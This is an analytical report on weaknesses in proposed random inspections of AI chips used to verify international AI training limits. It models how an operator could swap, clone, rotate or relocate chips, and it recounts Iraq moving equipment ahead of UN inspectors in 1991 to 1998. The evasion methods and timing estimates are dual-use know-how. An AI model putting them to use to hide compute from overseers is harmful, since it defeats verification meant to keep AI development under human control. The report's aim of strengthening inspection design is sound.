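# Swapping, cloning and moving AI chips to defeat random inspections

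## How random chip inspection works and where it can be cheated

Random chip inspection is a proposed way to check that the owner of many AI chips has not used them to train a forbidden AI model. An inspector examines a random sample of the owner's chips and draws a conclusion about all of them. Governments might want such a check if they had agreed to limit the scale of AI training but did not trust one another to comply. The idea goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Several groups have since revised the design, but no government or international body runs such inspections.

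### Chips, clusters and the case for sampling

An AI chip here means a data-centre processor that does the arithmetic of training and running large AI models. The Nvidia H100 is a common example. It differs from a gaming card mainly in how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. Shavit gives 900 gigabytes a second for the H100 and 64 for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card. A server is a computer that houses several AI chips, often eight, and an ordinary processor (the host) that assigns their work. A cluster is many servers wired together so that they can share one job.

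A large model does not fit on one chip, so training needs a cluster. The model consists of weights, possibly hundreds of billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. The party running the chips (the "operator") splits the weights among them, so after every step each chip holds an up-to-date fragment of the model. A chip that took part in a forbidden run (an "illicit chip") has therefore held evidence of that run in its memory.

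A sample might be enough because a training run large enough to worry anyone occupies hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the inspector needs to find only one of them. Shavit supposes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so checking every chip in a world stock of ten million once a year could take up to 10,000 inspectors. For the same stock, he calculates that sampling about 232,000 chips a year, the work of 232 inspectors, would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations within a month of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate depends on inspectors actually seeing the chips selected for the sample.

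### Shavit's procedure, step by step

Shavit assumes an operator that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The procedure has to work even though this operator owns the building, employs the staff and has unlimited physical access to the chips.

Random chip inspection starts with a log that each chip keeps of its own activity, long before an inspector arrives. At random moments, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the device, briefly pauses the work and copies the fragment of weights then in memory to storage that the operator controls. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short string that anyone with the same data can recompute but that nobody can feasibly turn back into the data. The chip either keeps this hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it with a secret key and sends it to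 a server that the inspector trusts. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. Hashing lets the operator keep its model confidential until a dispute or a check requires it to reveal more.

Inspectors also need a trusted list of every chip's identity and owner, which Shavit calls a chip-owner directory and this report calls a chip register. (Later versions add each chip's declared location.) He argues that building one is plausible because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips with fine enough features in 2023. Monitors would follow the silicon from the factory through cutting and packaging to the final buyer, and whoever last held anything that went missing would be responsible for it. The register needs an update whenever an owner resells or breaks a chip. If an operator reported that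 a large number of its chips had been destroyed beyond recognition, Shavit would have the inspectors investigate whether it was lying.

The inspector then draws chips at random from the register and asks the operator to produce them. Either an inspector travels to the data centre, or the operator sends the chips to a neutral site, after taking out sensitive parts such as storage drives. At that point the examination itself is short:

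1. The inspector compares the chip's serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip so that it can be read both by eye and electronically, with the number drawn. A match is supposed to establish that this is the selected chip and that the operator has not quietly sold it.
2. The inspector reads the hashes out of the usage log.
3. The inspector looks for physical damage to the chip, especially to the parts that enforce logging.

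Random inspections depend heavily on the damage check. Chips can already prove their identity and software remotely by attestation, a cryptographic statement signed with a secret key stored inside the chip. Shavit expects attestation to deter most operators but not to stop a well-resourced one, since hardware specialists generally accept that unlimited physical access defeats such protections. He hopes that most such attacks leave marks that an inspector holding the chip would find.

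To explain each hash, the operator must supply a training transcript, meaning the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model that led to the hashed snapshot. The inspector and operator then re-run selected stretches of the transcript on a small cluster they both trust and check whether the result matches. No one had a provably secure method for this when Shavit wrote, and he lists it as an open problem. He also concedes that many chips already on the market lack the security features the scheme requires.

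### What later authors kept and what they changed

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a similar procedure, in which inspectors name a random sample of chips by identifier, the operator gives them access, and they check the chips for tampering. Baker adds that inspections should often come at short notice and at random times to prevent cover-ups. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes chip identifiers and activity logs in its list of ten methods. It notes that operators would probably respond to data-centre inspections by hiding unauthorised hardware and doctoring the logs.

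The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, proposed a bigger change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) keeps the register and the random sample, but its plan for locating chips uses the sample only to confirm that the expected chips are present at the declared site. Because routine visits might be too infrequent to catch an operator moving chips out and using them between inspections, the plan adds security cameras, perimeter controls and continuous monitoring for that case. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes further and gives inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, at least at first.

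In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, propose six layers of verification, of which logging by the chip is only one. The others are devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance on its own once fully built. They also warn that operators could probably get round the technical layers until much more research is done.

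None of these authors ran a trial in which random inspection failed. They mostly assumed a harsher opponent, and Scher and Thiergart consider a state that might spend billions of dollars on evasion. Sampling still looks attractive for narrower aims. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends checking the serial numbers of a random sample of exported chips on site, which American export officials or accredited auditors could start doing within about a year. That check would show whether the chips are still where the buyer said they would be, but not what they had computed.

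### The assumption underneath

Every version of the scheme uses the chips an inspector examines to draw conclusions about the chips left in the racks. Those conclusions are sound only if each examined chip is the one that was selected and nobody has altered it since it was used. In practice, three conditions must hold. The chip presented must be the one whose number was drawn, its log must accurately record what it did, and it must be where the register lists it, within the inspector's reach.

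In a substitution, the operator presents a clean chip in place of the one the inspector selected. For example, if the inspector selects a chip that was used in a forbidden run, the operator can fetch an unused spare from the storeroom, and the inspector will read a log that shows no trace of the run. The inspector may carry out every later step correctly and still be examining the wrong chip.

A serial-number check should expose a swap this crude, so an operator would want a cloned identifier, which is a copy of one chip's label, serial number or secret key presented by another device. The spare from the storeroom would then carry the number the inspector asked for. This again breaks the link between the chip selected and the chip inspected, but how badly depends on what the operator has copied. Avellar and Grunewald think it may be possible to forge the serial numbers on chips and racks,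 and suggest using them only as a first screen, then confirming with attestation from a powered-on chip. A copied label would not help the operator pass attestation, but a copied key would let a different device answer as the selected chip, possibly from a different building. Shavit notes that a stolen key would also let an operator fake the log. Scher and Thiergart observe that the H100 contains such a key and that it is unclear how well Nvidia has secured it.

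Shuffling means rotating chips between permitted and forbidden work, or between a pool that inspectors sample and one that they do not. It attacks the link from chip to log. Suppose an operator uses each chip for two days on the forbidden run, then returns it to ordinary customers. If chips take a snapshot once every ten days on average, the rate in Shavit's worked example, about four in five will have no snapshot of the forbidden run.

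Shavit proves that spreading a training run over more chips, each used for less time, never lowers the chance of detection. The run needs a fixed amount of chip time, so using each chip less means using more chips, and the expected number of snapshots among them stays the same. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even when the run lasts a hundred times as long. Both results depend on every chip staying in the stock from which the inspector draws. Rotating chips becomes dangerous when it moves used chips out of that stock before the draw, and Shavit's analysis of evasion does not cover that case. MIRI's treaty evidently addresses something like it, since it forbids operators of small unmonitored stocks to let chips be "rotated among sites to defeat monitoring".

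In relocation, the operator breaks the link between chip and place by moving chips to another room or site so that inspectors do not find them. For example, an inspector might announce a visit on Monday, and the operator might move two racks to a warehouse across town by Wednesday. How much the operator can move depends on the notice period, the time between the operator learning of an inspection and the inspector getting access to the items. A movement freeze, which requires the operator to stop moving inspectable items once inspectors have announced a visit, is meant to prevent relocation during that period.

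Relocation leaves a gap that substitution does not. If the operator cannproduce a chip listed in the register, the inspector can tell that it is missing, and in Shavit's scheme a refusal or failure to comply is itself a sign of guilt. An operator facing a good register therefore has reason to combine methods, moving the real chip away and filling its slot with a stand-in that has a cloned identifier. American prosecutors allege a scheme of this kind in a 2026 smuggling case, with dummy servers in place of real ones.

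### Chips that no register lists

All four methods involve chips that the inspector knows about. An operator might instead train on chips it never declared, and no sample of declared chips would include those, however large or honestly drawn. Baker and colleagues separate the task of accounting for the use of known data centres from that of establishing that nobody has hidden ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly notes that methods for checking how chips are used require a known owner who cooperates, whereas a covert violator might have a small secret data centre that nobody monitors.

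Finding such sites relies on intelligence agencies, power records, informants and control of the supply chain, and it gets harder as the sites get smaller. Scher and colleagues judge that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for buildings.

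An operator could turn declared chips into undeclared ones by reporting working chips as scrapped, which would remove them from the register and from the random selection. MIRI's draft treaty closes this route by counting broken chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction. Unless it has been reported as scrapped, a relocated chip is still on the register, so inspectors can ask to see it by its number, which they can't do with an undeclared chip.

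### Where the evidence comes from

No random inspection regime for AI chips is in operation, so there is no record of operators cheating on inspections or of inspectors catching them. The available evidence is of six other kinds. Probability models show how much a given amount of swapping or shuffling lowers the chance of detection. The United Nations inspections in Iraq in the 1990s show a state moving equipment ahead of inspectors who were looking for it. Arms-control treaties provide tested rules on notice, movement and tagging, but for missiles and warheads, which are larger and fewer than chips. Smuggling prosecutions involve AI servers themselves, but consist largely of allegations. Laboratory tests measure whether a hardware fingerprint, a pattern of manufacturing variation unique to one chip, can distinguish that chip from others of the same design. Design studies propose ways for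 inspectors to track chips between visits, mostly with equipment that nobody has yet built or tested against a determined opponent.

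## What swapping and shuffling do to the chance of detection

An inspector who examines 60 of an operator's 100,000 chips a year could have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run for an AI model with a trillion weights. This figure comes from Shavit's table of how many chips inspectors would have to sample for training runs of different sizes. The calculation assumes that the operator hands over every chip the inspector selects. The model below drops that assumption. It is an illustration made for this report, and its swapping rates are invented.

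Shavit projects that the trillion-weight run would need 1.27 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 1.47 million days of work by one H100. To finish within a year, the operator would need about 4,030 chips, roughly 4% of its stock. Shavit's inspectors take samples every month during the run. In the model, the inspector instead draws all 60 chips after the run ends, which simplifies the arithmetic. By then, practically every illicit chip has a snapshot of the run in its usage log.

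### Swapping the selected chips

If an operator owns C chips and k of them are illicit, a chip drawn at random is innocent with probability 1 − k/C. An inspector who draws s chips finds nothing only if all of them are innocent, so:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − k/C)^s

With C = 100,000, k = 4,030 and s = 60, the chance of detection is 91.5%. Shavit's figure is slightly lower because he allows for chips that have not yet taken a snapshot when the inspector examines them.

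Now suppose that the operator replaces a selected illicit chip with a clean stand-in with probability q, and that the inspector notices a stand-in with probability r. The inspector can catch the operator in two ways: the real chip arrives (probability 1 − q), or a stand-in arrives and the inspector recognises it (probability qr). The formula becomes:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − (k/C)(1 − q + qr))^s

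Swapping therefore has the same effect as reducing the number of illicit chips. If the operator swaps nine in ten and the inspector notices none of the swaps, the chance of detection drops from 91.5% to 21.5%, as if there were 403 illicit chips instead of 4,030. If the inspector notices half of the stand-ins, the chance is 73.9%.

Noticing a substitute chip counts as a detection here. It would prove that the operator had presented the wrong chip, but it would not show what the missing chip had computed. Ordinary repairs also change which chip is in which server, so an inspector would need repair records before treating a mismatch as cheating.

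Inspectors could try to make up for swapping by examining more chips. Without swaps, 56 chips give a 90% chance of detection. If the operator swaps nine in ten of the selected illicit chips unnoticed, the inspector needs about 570. That is still under 1% of the stock, so it may be practical, but larger samples stop helping as the operator gets better at swapping. If the operator swaps every selected illicit chip unnoticed, no sample will find any, however large. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker notes that random sampling finds violations quickly when the stock of compliant items is not vastly larger than the number of non-compliant ones. Successful swapping breaks this condition because it leaves few illicit chips for the inspector to find, though the operator keeps them all.

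Better recognition and bigger samples can partly substitute for each other. At q = 0.9, an inspector who samples 60 chips would have to notice about 93% of stand-ins to get back to a 90% chance of detection, while one who samples 120 would have to notice only about 41%. So a fairly poor identity test is very useful to an inspector who can double the sample, as long as its failures are independent of one another. The last part of this section explains why that assumption is important.

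Nuclear inspection calculations include a similar factor. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) works out how often inspectors should visit uranium enrichment plants. One of its formulas includes the probability that an inspector who measures a falsified uranium cylinder will recognise it as false. The paper sets that probability to one. This is reasonable for uranium, because inspectors weigh the cylinder, measure its radiation and take samples, all of which directly test what they want to know. A clean stand-in chip would pass any direct test of its log, because its log really is clean. An inspector can catch it only by noticing that it is the wrong chip, so r depends on how hard it is to copy a chip's identity.

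### Naming the chips first or naming the site first

How often the operator can swap chips depends heavily on what the inspector reveals before getting access. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 100,000 chips are at one site. A sample of 60 contains about 2.4 illicit chips on average, and five or fewer about 97% of the time. If the inspector sends the list of selected chips ahead, the operator has to replace only the few illicit chips on it. The operator also knows that the inspector will not ask for any other chips, so any clean chip not on the list can serve as a stand-in, provided the operator can pass it off under the selected chip's number.

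The operator's task is much harder if the inspector names only the site, waits until all movement has stopped, and then draws the numbers. The operator must then prepare for every possible draw, so to be safe it has to clear all 4,030 illicit chips, which fill about 504 servers at eight chips each. Clean chips from elsewhere on the register no longer help, because the inspector might draw their numbers too and find them missing. The operator would need thousands of spare chips whose numbers the inspector could not draw. It could not leave gaps in the racks either, because Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count the chips at a site as well as check their identifiers.

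Under some published designs, the operator learns in advance which chips will be inspected. Avellar and Grunewald suggest "random return requests" for exported chips, in which American officials would name chips by serial number and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby embassy, consulate or commercial office. The requests are meant to check whether the chips are still in the right country, and the short deadline helps because an owner who had smuggled a chip abroad might not get it back in time. But if the inspector wanted to read usage logs, the same deadline would give the operator a day or two to find two or three stand-ins. Avellar and Grunewald warn that staff would need to recognise replicas, as well as serial numbers stripped from one chip and fixed to another. In the terms of the model, they accept a high q and rely on a high r. Their method helps to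 raise r because the inspector receives the chip and can examine it with better equipment than a visitor could carry into a data centre.

Shavit's option of sending selected chips to a neutral inspection site has the same weakness, because the operator must know which chips to send. He expects security-conscious operators to prefer this option because it keeps inspectors out of their buildings. As a compromise, inspectors could draw the numbers on site and escort the chips out themselves. The operator would lose some privacy, but would have no time to swap chips between selection and collection.

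Drawing the numbers on site helps only if the chips have stopped moving. Baker describes an operator who moves hidden chips during the inspection into areas the inspectors will not search or have already searched. He proposes posting inspectors at the exits of rooms and of the building to check whatever leaves. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the building with its declared design, so the operator cannot use a hidden room, and installing tamper-evident cameras to watch for chips being diverted.

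### How much an operator can clear in the notice period

When inspectors name the site first, the threat from swapping depends on how much time the operator has before the movement freeze. The number of chips it can replace in that time is the smallest of three quantities: its removal rate multiplied by the notice period, its supply of clean spares, and the number of illicit chips. If it replaces m chips, then q in the formula is m/k.

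The removal rate in the following table, ten servers an hour, is a guess. The table also assumes that the operator has enough spares and that the inspector notices none of them.

| Notice period | Illicit chips replaced | Chance of detection with 60 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91.5% |
| 2 hours | 160 | 90.6% |
| 24 hours | 1,920 | 72.2% |
| 48 hours | 3,840 | 10.8% |
| About 50 hours | 4,030 | 0% |

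The first day of notice lowers the chance of detection by about 19 percentage points, and the second lowers it by about 61 more. The inspector needs to find only one illicit chip, so an operator who has cleared nearly half of them is still likely to be caught. To be safe, the operator must clear most of the rest. The inspector can therefore give some notice, as long as it is well short of the time the operator needs to clear all the illicit chips.

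That time is uncertain, however. A crew that removed 40 servers an hour would finish in under 13 hours, which would make a 24-hour notice period useless to the inspector. If the operator received the list of chips in advance, even the slower crew, at ten servers an hour, would have to open only two or three servers. That would take about 15 minutes, so no practical notice period would be short enough.

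The supply of spares may limit swapping more than the speed of the crew does. An operator with 1,000 clean spares could reduce the chance of detection only to 84.2%, even with a month's notice. Using real AI chips as spares would be expensive. Dummies would be cheaper, but an inspector who switched them on would notice. Controlling the supply of new chips therefore makes swapping harder at declared sites.

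For enrichment plants, Boyer and colleagues propose video surveillance to detect an operator removing undeclared cylinders between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival. Inspectors could switch the cameras on when the inspection began rather than record all year. In a data centre, the same arrangement would not change the operator's removal rate, but it would raise the chance that inspectors noticed a swap, because a crew emptying hundreds of servers is much easier to see than a copied serial number.

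### Why rotating chips can leave more evidence

Shuffling is likely to make detection easier as long as usage logs persist. If the operator moves the forbidden work to a new set of chips each month, no chip does very much of it, but each new set adds to the number of chips that carry evidence.

At Shavit's rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, 1.47 million chip-days produce about 147,000 snapshots, however the operator arranges the work. If the operator uses a fixed set of 4,030 chips, each collects about 36 snapshots over the year, nearly all of them redundant because one is enough to link a chip to the run. If the operator changes chips every 30 days, it uses 49,000 chips, and each collects three snapshots on average. About 5% of these chips collect none (e^−3, assuming snapshots are taken at random), and the remaining 46,600 or so each carry evidence of the run.

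Nearly half the stock is now illicit and marked, so an inspector needs to check only four chips for a 90% chance of detection, instead of 56. Swapping also becomes harder, because an operator who sees the list in advance must replace about 28 of the 60 selected chips instead of two or three. Even if the operator swaps nine in ten of those unnoticed, the inspector's chance of detection is 94.3%, higher than for a fixed set of chips with no swapping.

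Faster rotation would not let the operator avoid detection in this example. Using each chip for only two days would leave most of them without a snapshot, but the run would then need 735,000 chips. If the operator divided the work evenly among its 100,000 chips, each would run for about 15 days and about 77% would be marked. This result agrees with Shavit's proof about spreading a run over more chips, and it relies on the same assumptions, several of which an operator could try to violate.

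The most important assumption is that the log survives. If the operator can erase a chip's log when the chip leaves the forbidden run, inspectors can detect the run only from chips currently working on it. With monthly rotation, that is about 2,750 marked chips on an average day during the run and none after it ends. The timing of inspections then matters as much as their size. Boyer and colleagues analyze the same problem at a plant that secretly enriches extra uranium. In their example, undeclared cylinders are present on only 19 of the 351 days when cheating is possible, so inspectors have to make 13 random visits a year for a 50% chance of finding them. Shavit's option of keeping signed records on a trusted server would prevent this erasure, because each record leaves the chip before the operator has a reason to wipe it.

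An operator could also write off used chips as lost or destroyed, but rotation makes this more conspicuous because the operator would have to report losing 49,000 chips, half the stock. Without rotation, the operator would write off a fixed set of 4,030, or 4% of the stock. A loss of 4% in one year is about nine times the rate of honest physical replacement that Avellar and Grunewald cite, but it might seem normal if spread over several years. An operator planning to write off chips would do better to keep the forbidden work on as few as possible and avoid shuffling.

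The calculation also fails if inspectors sample rack slots instead of individual chips. An inspector who asks to see "rack 12, slot 3" will read the log of whatever chip is there that day. The operator can move used chips to a storeroom or another building and fill the slots with clean ones, none of which needs a false identity. Inspectors can avoid this by drawing chip numbers from the register, because the operator must then produce the chips drawn, including any used ones that have been moved.

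Even after selecting a chip, inspectors may be unable to check it if the operator says it has just been shipped elsewhere. Baker proposes requiring data centres and storage sites to hold chips for a minimum period between receiving them and sending them on, an idea he takes from "mailbox" declarations in nuclear inspections. A plant's operator records its stock every day on a tamper-resistant computer, before knowing whether inspectors will come, and agrees to keep the declared items on site for a set time. The operator has therefore already committed to any false declaration by the time inspectors arrive.

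The International Atomic Energy Agency tried short-notice random inspections at a Westinghouse nuclear fuel plant in 1993. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes eight unannounced inspections over six months, most of them by inspectors who had just travelled from Canada. The plant's staff cooperated, so the trial tested whether the routine was workable more than whether it could withstand cheating.

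Longer holding periods allow fewer inspections. For a 50% chance of detection at an enrichment plant, Boyer and colleagues compare schedules ranging from six inspections a year with a 32-day hold to 18 with an 11-day hold. In each schedule, the number of inspections multiplied by the length of the hold is roughly 200 days. They favour 10 to 14 inspections a year, because operators dislike long holds and inspectors dislike frequent trips. Data centres might accept a long hold more readily than a fuel plant would, since they normally keep chips for years, but an operator that often moves servers between sites would object.

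### When swaps succeed or fail together

Some of the model's simplifications hardly matter. For example, the formula assumes that the inspector puts each chip back before drawing the next. Real inspectors wouldn't do this, but for a sample of 60 chips out of 100,000, the resulting error is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The International Atomic Energy Agency's working formula for sample sizes is also an approximation. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that an exact calculation would reduce the agency's samples by at most three items.

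The formula's assumption that each swap succeeds or fails independently matters far more. In practice, the same insider warning, crate of spares and method of copying serial numbers would probably work for every chip in the sample. Suppose that q = 0.9 means that the operator is fully prepared for nine inspections in ten and unprepared for the tenth. If the inspector never notices a stand-in, the chance of detection is 9.2% instead of 21.5%. It can never exceed 10%, because a prepared operator swaps every illicit chip however many the inspector selects.

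Recognition may also be all-or-nothing for each kind of forgery. A test that detects half of all stand-ins may catch every forgery of one kind and none of another, in which case the operator needs only to use the kind it misses.

| Assumption | 60 chips inspected | 600 chips inspected |
|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 91.5% | over 99.9% |
| q = 0.9, r = 0, each swap independent | 21.5% | 91.1% |
| q = 0.9, r = 0, all swaps succeed or none do | 9.2% | 10.0% |
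| q = 0.9, r = 0.5, everything independent | 73.9% | over 99.9% |
| q = 0.9, r = 0.5, swaps and recognition both all-or-nothing | 50.3% | 55.0% |

When swaps succeed or fail together, making the sample ten times larger barely raises the chance of detection. Making more visits helps more than making each visit larger. If the inspector splits the same 60 chips into 12 visits of five, and the operator's readiness varies independently from one visit to the next, the chance of detection when r = 0 rises from 9.2% to 20.2%, close to what the independent model gives. Using different identity tests on different visits would help similarly, since the operator would need a stand-in that could pass all of them.

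None of this works against an operator who is always ready. An operator also has good reason to swap whenever it can, because an illicit chip presented with its log intact is certain to be detected, while a stand-in might pass. The value of q therefore depends more on the operator's ability to swap than on its willingness to take the risk, and a cautious inspector would plan for a value close to one. The formula then reduces to 1 − (1 − rk/C)^s, in which the only protection against swapping is the inspector's ability to tell one chip from another. That ability has to be estimated from tests on actual hardware and from past attempts to pass off one object as another, since it cannot be derived from a probability model.

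## Equipment moved ahead of UN inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 1998

The previous section's estimate of how quickly an operator could clear a site before inspectors got in was a guess. Iraq provides a real case from the 1990s, when its government repeatedly moved banned equipment away from United Nations inspectors. Inspectors, aircraft and satellites recorded some of those moves.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. It required Iraq to declare and give up its material for nuclear weapons, its chemical and biological weapons, and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took on the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. UNSCOM could also send the IAEA to sites that Iraq had not declared. According to the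 *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, an exchange of letters in May 1991 gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice. Tucker (1996), who had served as an UNSCOM inspector, points out in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that no negotiated treaty could be as intrusive, because the Security Council imposed these terms on a country that had just lost a war.

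### The calutron magnets, May to July 1991

A calutron enriches uranium, which means it raises the share of the lighter uranium atoms that a bomb needs. It turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a powerful magnet. The lighter atoms curve more tightly, so the machine can collect them separately. The United States used calutrons in the Second World War and then gave them up for a better method, so few American analysts in 1991 knew what a calutron plant looked like. The magnets were steel discs 12 to 15 feet across and weighed about 40 tons each.

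*IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) gives the agency's account. Thorne belonged to the IAEA team that ran the inspections and led one of the later ones. The first inspection lasted from 14 to 22 May. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, inspectors found bombed buildings with no equipment left in them. Some buildings seemed to have been damaged further after the bombing, and someone had scattered debris from elsewhere to hide traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said was for making transformers, inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for that purpose.

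Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqi crews digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away as soon as the team left the country. American veterans of the wartime calutron programme studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, and an informant helped explain what the discs were. A second team arrived on 22 June, mainly to find the discs.

The discs had gone to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad. Guards there turned the inspectors away on 23 and 25 June, according to a photo caption in the United Nations' *Field Coverage*. After protests at the highest level, the inspectors got in on 26 June and found no trace of the equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* later reported that an American satellite had meanwhile filmed cranes lifting dozens of discs out of the sand and onto tank transporters, which drove them to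 another camp. Washington passed the new location to the team's leader, David Kay, through the inspectors' base in Bahrain.

On 28 June the team drove to the second camp, near Fallujah, without telling Iraqi officials where it was going. Guards again refused to open the gate. While they argued, two inspectors climbed a nearby water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove off to intercept it and caught up with nearly 100 heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. The drivers had left in such a rush that much of the load was partly uncovered, loading ramps were loose and several vehicles had stalled. The inspectors photographed what they could. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, said that Iraqi soldiers fired into the air and tried to seize the cameras, according to a news report from that day, *U.N. to Send Special Mission to Baghdad*.

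Iraq gave way within ten days. *Iraq Concealment* (2008), an UNSCOM briefing published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says Iraq later admitted setting up a high-level committee on 30 June to deal with the weapons and equipment it had kept back. On 7 July Iraq declared that it had worked on enriching uranium by three methods, including calutrons, and gave inspectors a list of the equipment and its locations. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium. Most of the equipment was buried at sites across the desert. Iraqi crews had tried to blow some of it up, but the magnets were too thick. The committee also decided to destroy other banned weapons in secret, which later made them much harder to account for.

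The amount of warning Iraq had varied widely between inspections. Nearly six weeks passed between the resolution and the first inspection, which gave Iraq time to strip whole buildings. Another month passed before the second team arrived. At Abu Ghraib, Iraq gained three days by refusing entry and used them to remove dozens of 40-ton objects. At Fallujah, it had only as long as the guards could hold the team at the gate, which was enough time for the convoy to leave the camp but not to get out of sight. The inspectors had the same legal right to arrive without notice at both camps, but at Fallujah Iraq did not know where they were going, and somebody was watching the other exit.

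The size of the load also helped the inspectors. Moving a calutron magnet takes a crane, a heavy transporter and a road that can bear the weight, so a satellite could follow the move and a person on a water tower could see it. The inspectors did not seize the equipment that day, but their photographs were sufficient evidence because an expert could recognise a calutron magnet on sight and Iraq had not declared any.

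### Smaller loads and unread photographs

Inspectors had much more trouble following smaller equipment. In *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*, the Dutch and Slovenian ambassadors to the UN, Türk and van Walsum (1999), asked the Security Council to publish UNSCOM's last full report, which described several cases. Before UNSCOM's inspectors first arrived, Iraq took 197 pieces of glass equipment out of its main chemical weapons plant. It then moved them between sites around Baghdad until 1996 in shipping containers, which look the same from outside whatever they hold.

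In another case, an officer in the Special Republican Guard, an elite force that protected the regime, received missile-making tools and parts in July 1991. He hid them at a villa in a Baghdad suburb until the Guard moved them in March 1992. UNSCOM learned of this from the officer and others who took part.

Aerial photographs sometimes recorded a large movement that nobody understood until years later. Iraq eventually said that in July 1991 it had sent ten vehicles loaded with missile parts to Al Alam, a dry riverbed near Tikrit. When UNSCOM checked photographs from that month, it found more than 100 vehicles there, which had stayed until 18 July and then dispersed. Iraq never explained the other 90 or so, and the photographs could not show what those vehicles carried.

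UNSCOM asked for road checkpoint records and vehicle logs, but Iraq said there were none. The briefing in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection concludes that convoys controlled by Iraq's security services could pass through checkpoints without papers. A data centre's own gate records may be unreliable for a similar reason. If the people who run the gate are also hiding chips, they may not log the trucks that carry them.

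The photographs were more useful for testing Iraq's later statements. In *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council*, UNSCOM's next chairman, Butler (1998), gave the example of a site where Iraq said it had stored 15 biological warheads until 7 July 1991. Photographs showed that the warheads had been removed about ten days earlier. A dated image can disprove a false account of a movement even when it arrives too late to stop it.

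### The search for a "concealment mechanism"

In August 1995 Hussein Kamal, who had run Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then led UNSCOM to a chicken farm where, it said, Kamal had hidden about 150 crates of documents on banned weapons. UNSCOM realised that Iraq had misled it for four years and began to investigate how. It came to believe that Iraq had a permanent organisation for moving and hiding things, which UNSCOM called the concealment mechanism.

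One document from the farm was direct evidence of organised concealment, at least in 1991. It recorded orders for staff at Al Atheer, a nuclear weapons design site, to prepare for inspectors by removing evidence of their real work, taking documents to hiding places, altering the buildings, agreeing on cover stories and rehearsing with mock inspections. Iraq said that all such activity had ended by 1995, and UNSCOM tried to verify this between 1996 and 1998.

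UNSCOM named four bodies that it thought were involved. One was the Military Industrial Commission, which ran the weapons plants and would have provided technical knowledge. Iraq admitted the commission's part. Another was the Mukhabarat, the main intelligence service, which handled secret purchases abroad. UNSCOM had direct evidence of this after it discovered missile guidance parts on their way into Iraq in 1995. A third, the Special Republican Guard, provided vehicles and men, and photographs from 1991 showed its vehicles moving nuclear equipment.

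UNSCOM had less evidence about the fourth body, the Special Security Organisation, which it thought was in charge of the others. The Iraq Inquiry, a later British official investigation, kept UNSCOM's cautious wording in its summary of the findings, saying that UNSCOM had "assessed" that this organisation "appeared" to direct the effort.

The same caution applies to much of the evidence from 1996 onwards. The table lists reports from inspectors, witnesses and aircraft separately from UNSCOM's interpretation of them.

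| What UNSCOM had | What UNSCOM concluded |
|---|---|
| Photographs of vehicles moving at security sites beside presidential areas, during standoffs in June 1996 | The movements were part of concealment |
| Convoys that moved when inspections took place in August and September 1997 | Concealment was still going on |
| Missing files, emptied rooms and wiped computers at inspected sites | Iraq was not complying with inspections |
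| A farm manager's statement that security officers took over the chicken farm about ten days before UNSCOM saw it, and photographs showing that containers had left | Someone had sorted the documents and kept some back |

The conclusions about the convoys are the weakest. Inspectors photographed the cargo at Fallujah in 1991, but for the convoys of 1996 and 1997, UNSCOM reported when and where vehicles moved, not what they carried. Units assigned to protect Saddam Hussein might also have moved people, weapons or papers because foreign inspectors had arrived next to his palaces. UNSCOM accepted that friction at such places was "in some ways understandable". The wiped computers and emptied rooms are better evidence that Iraq was hiding something, but they don't show what it was.

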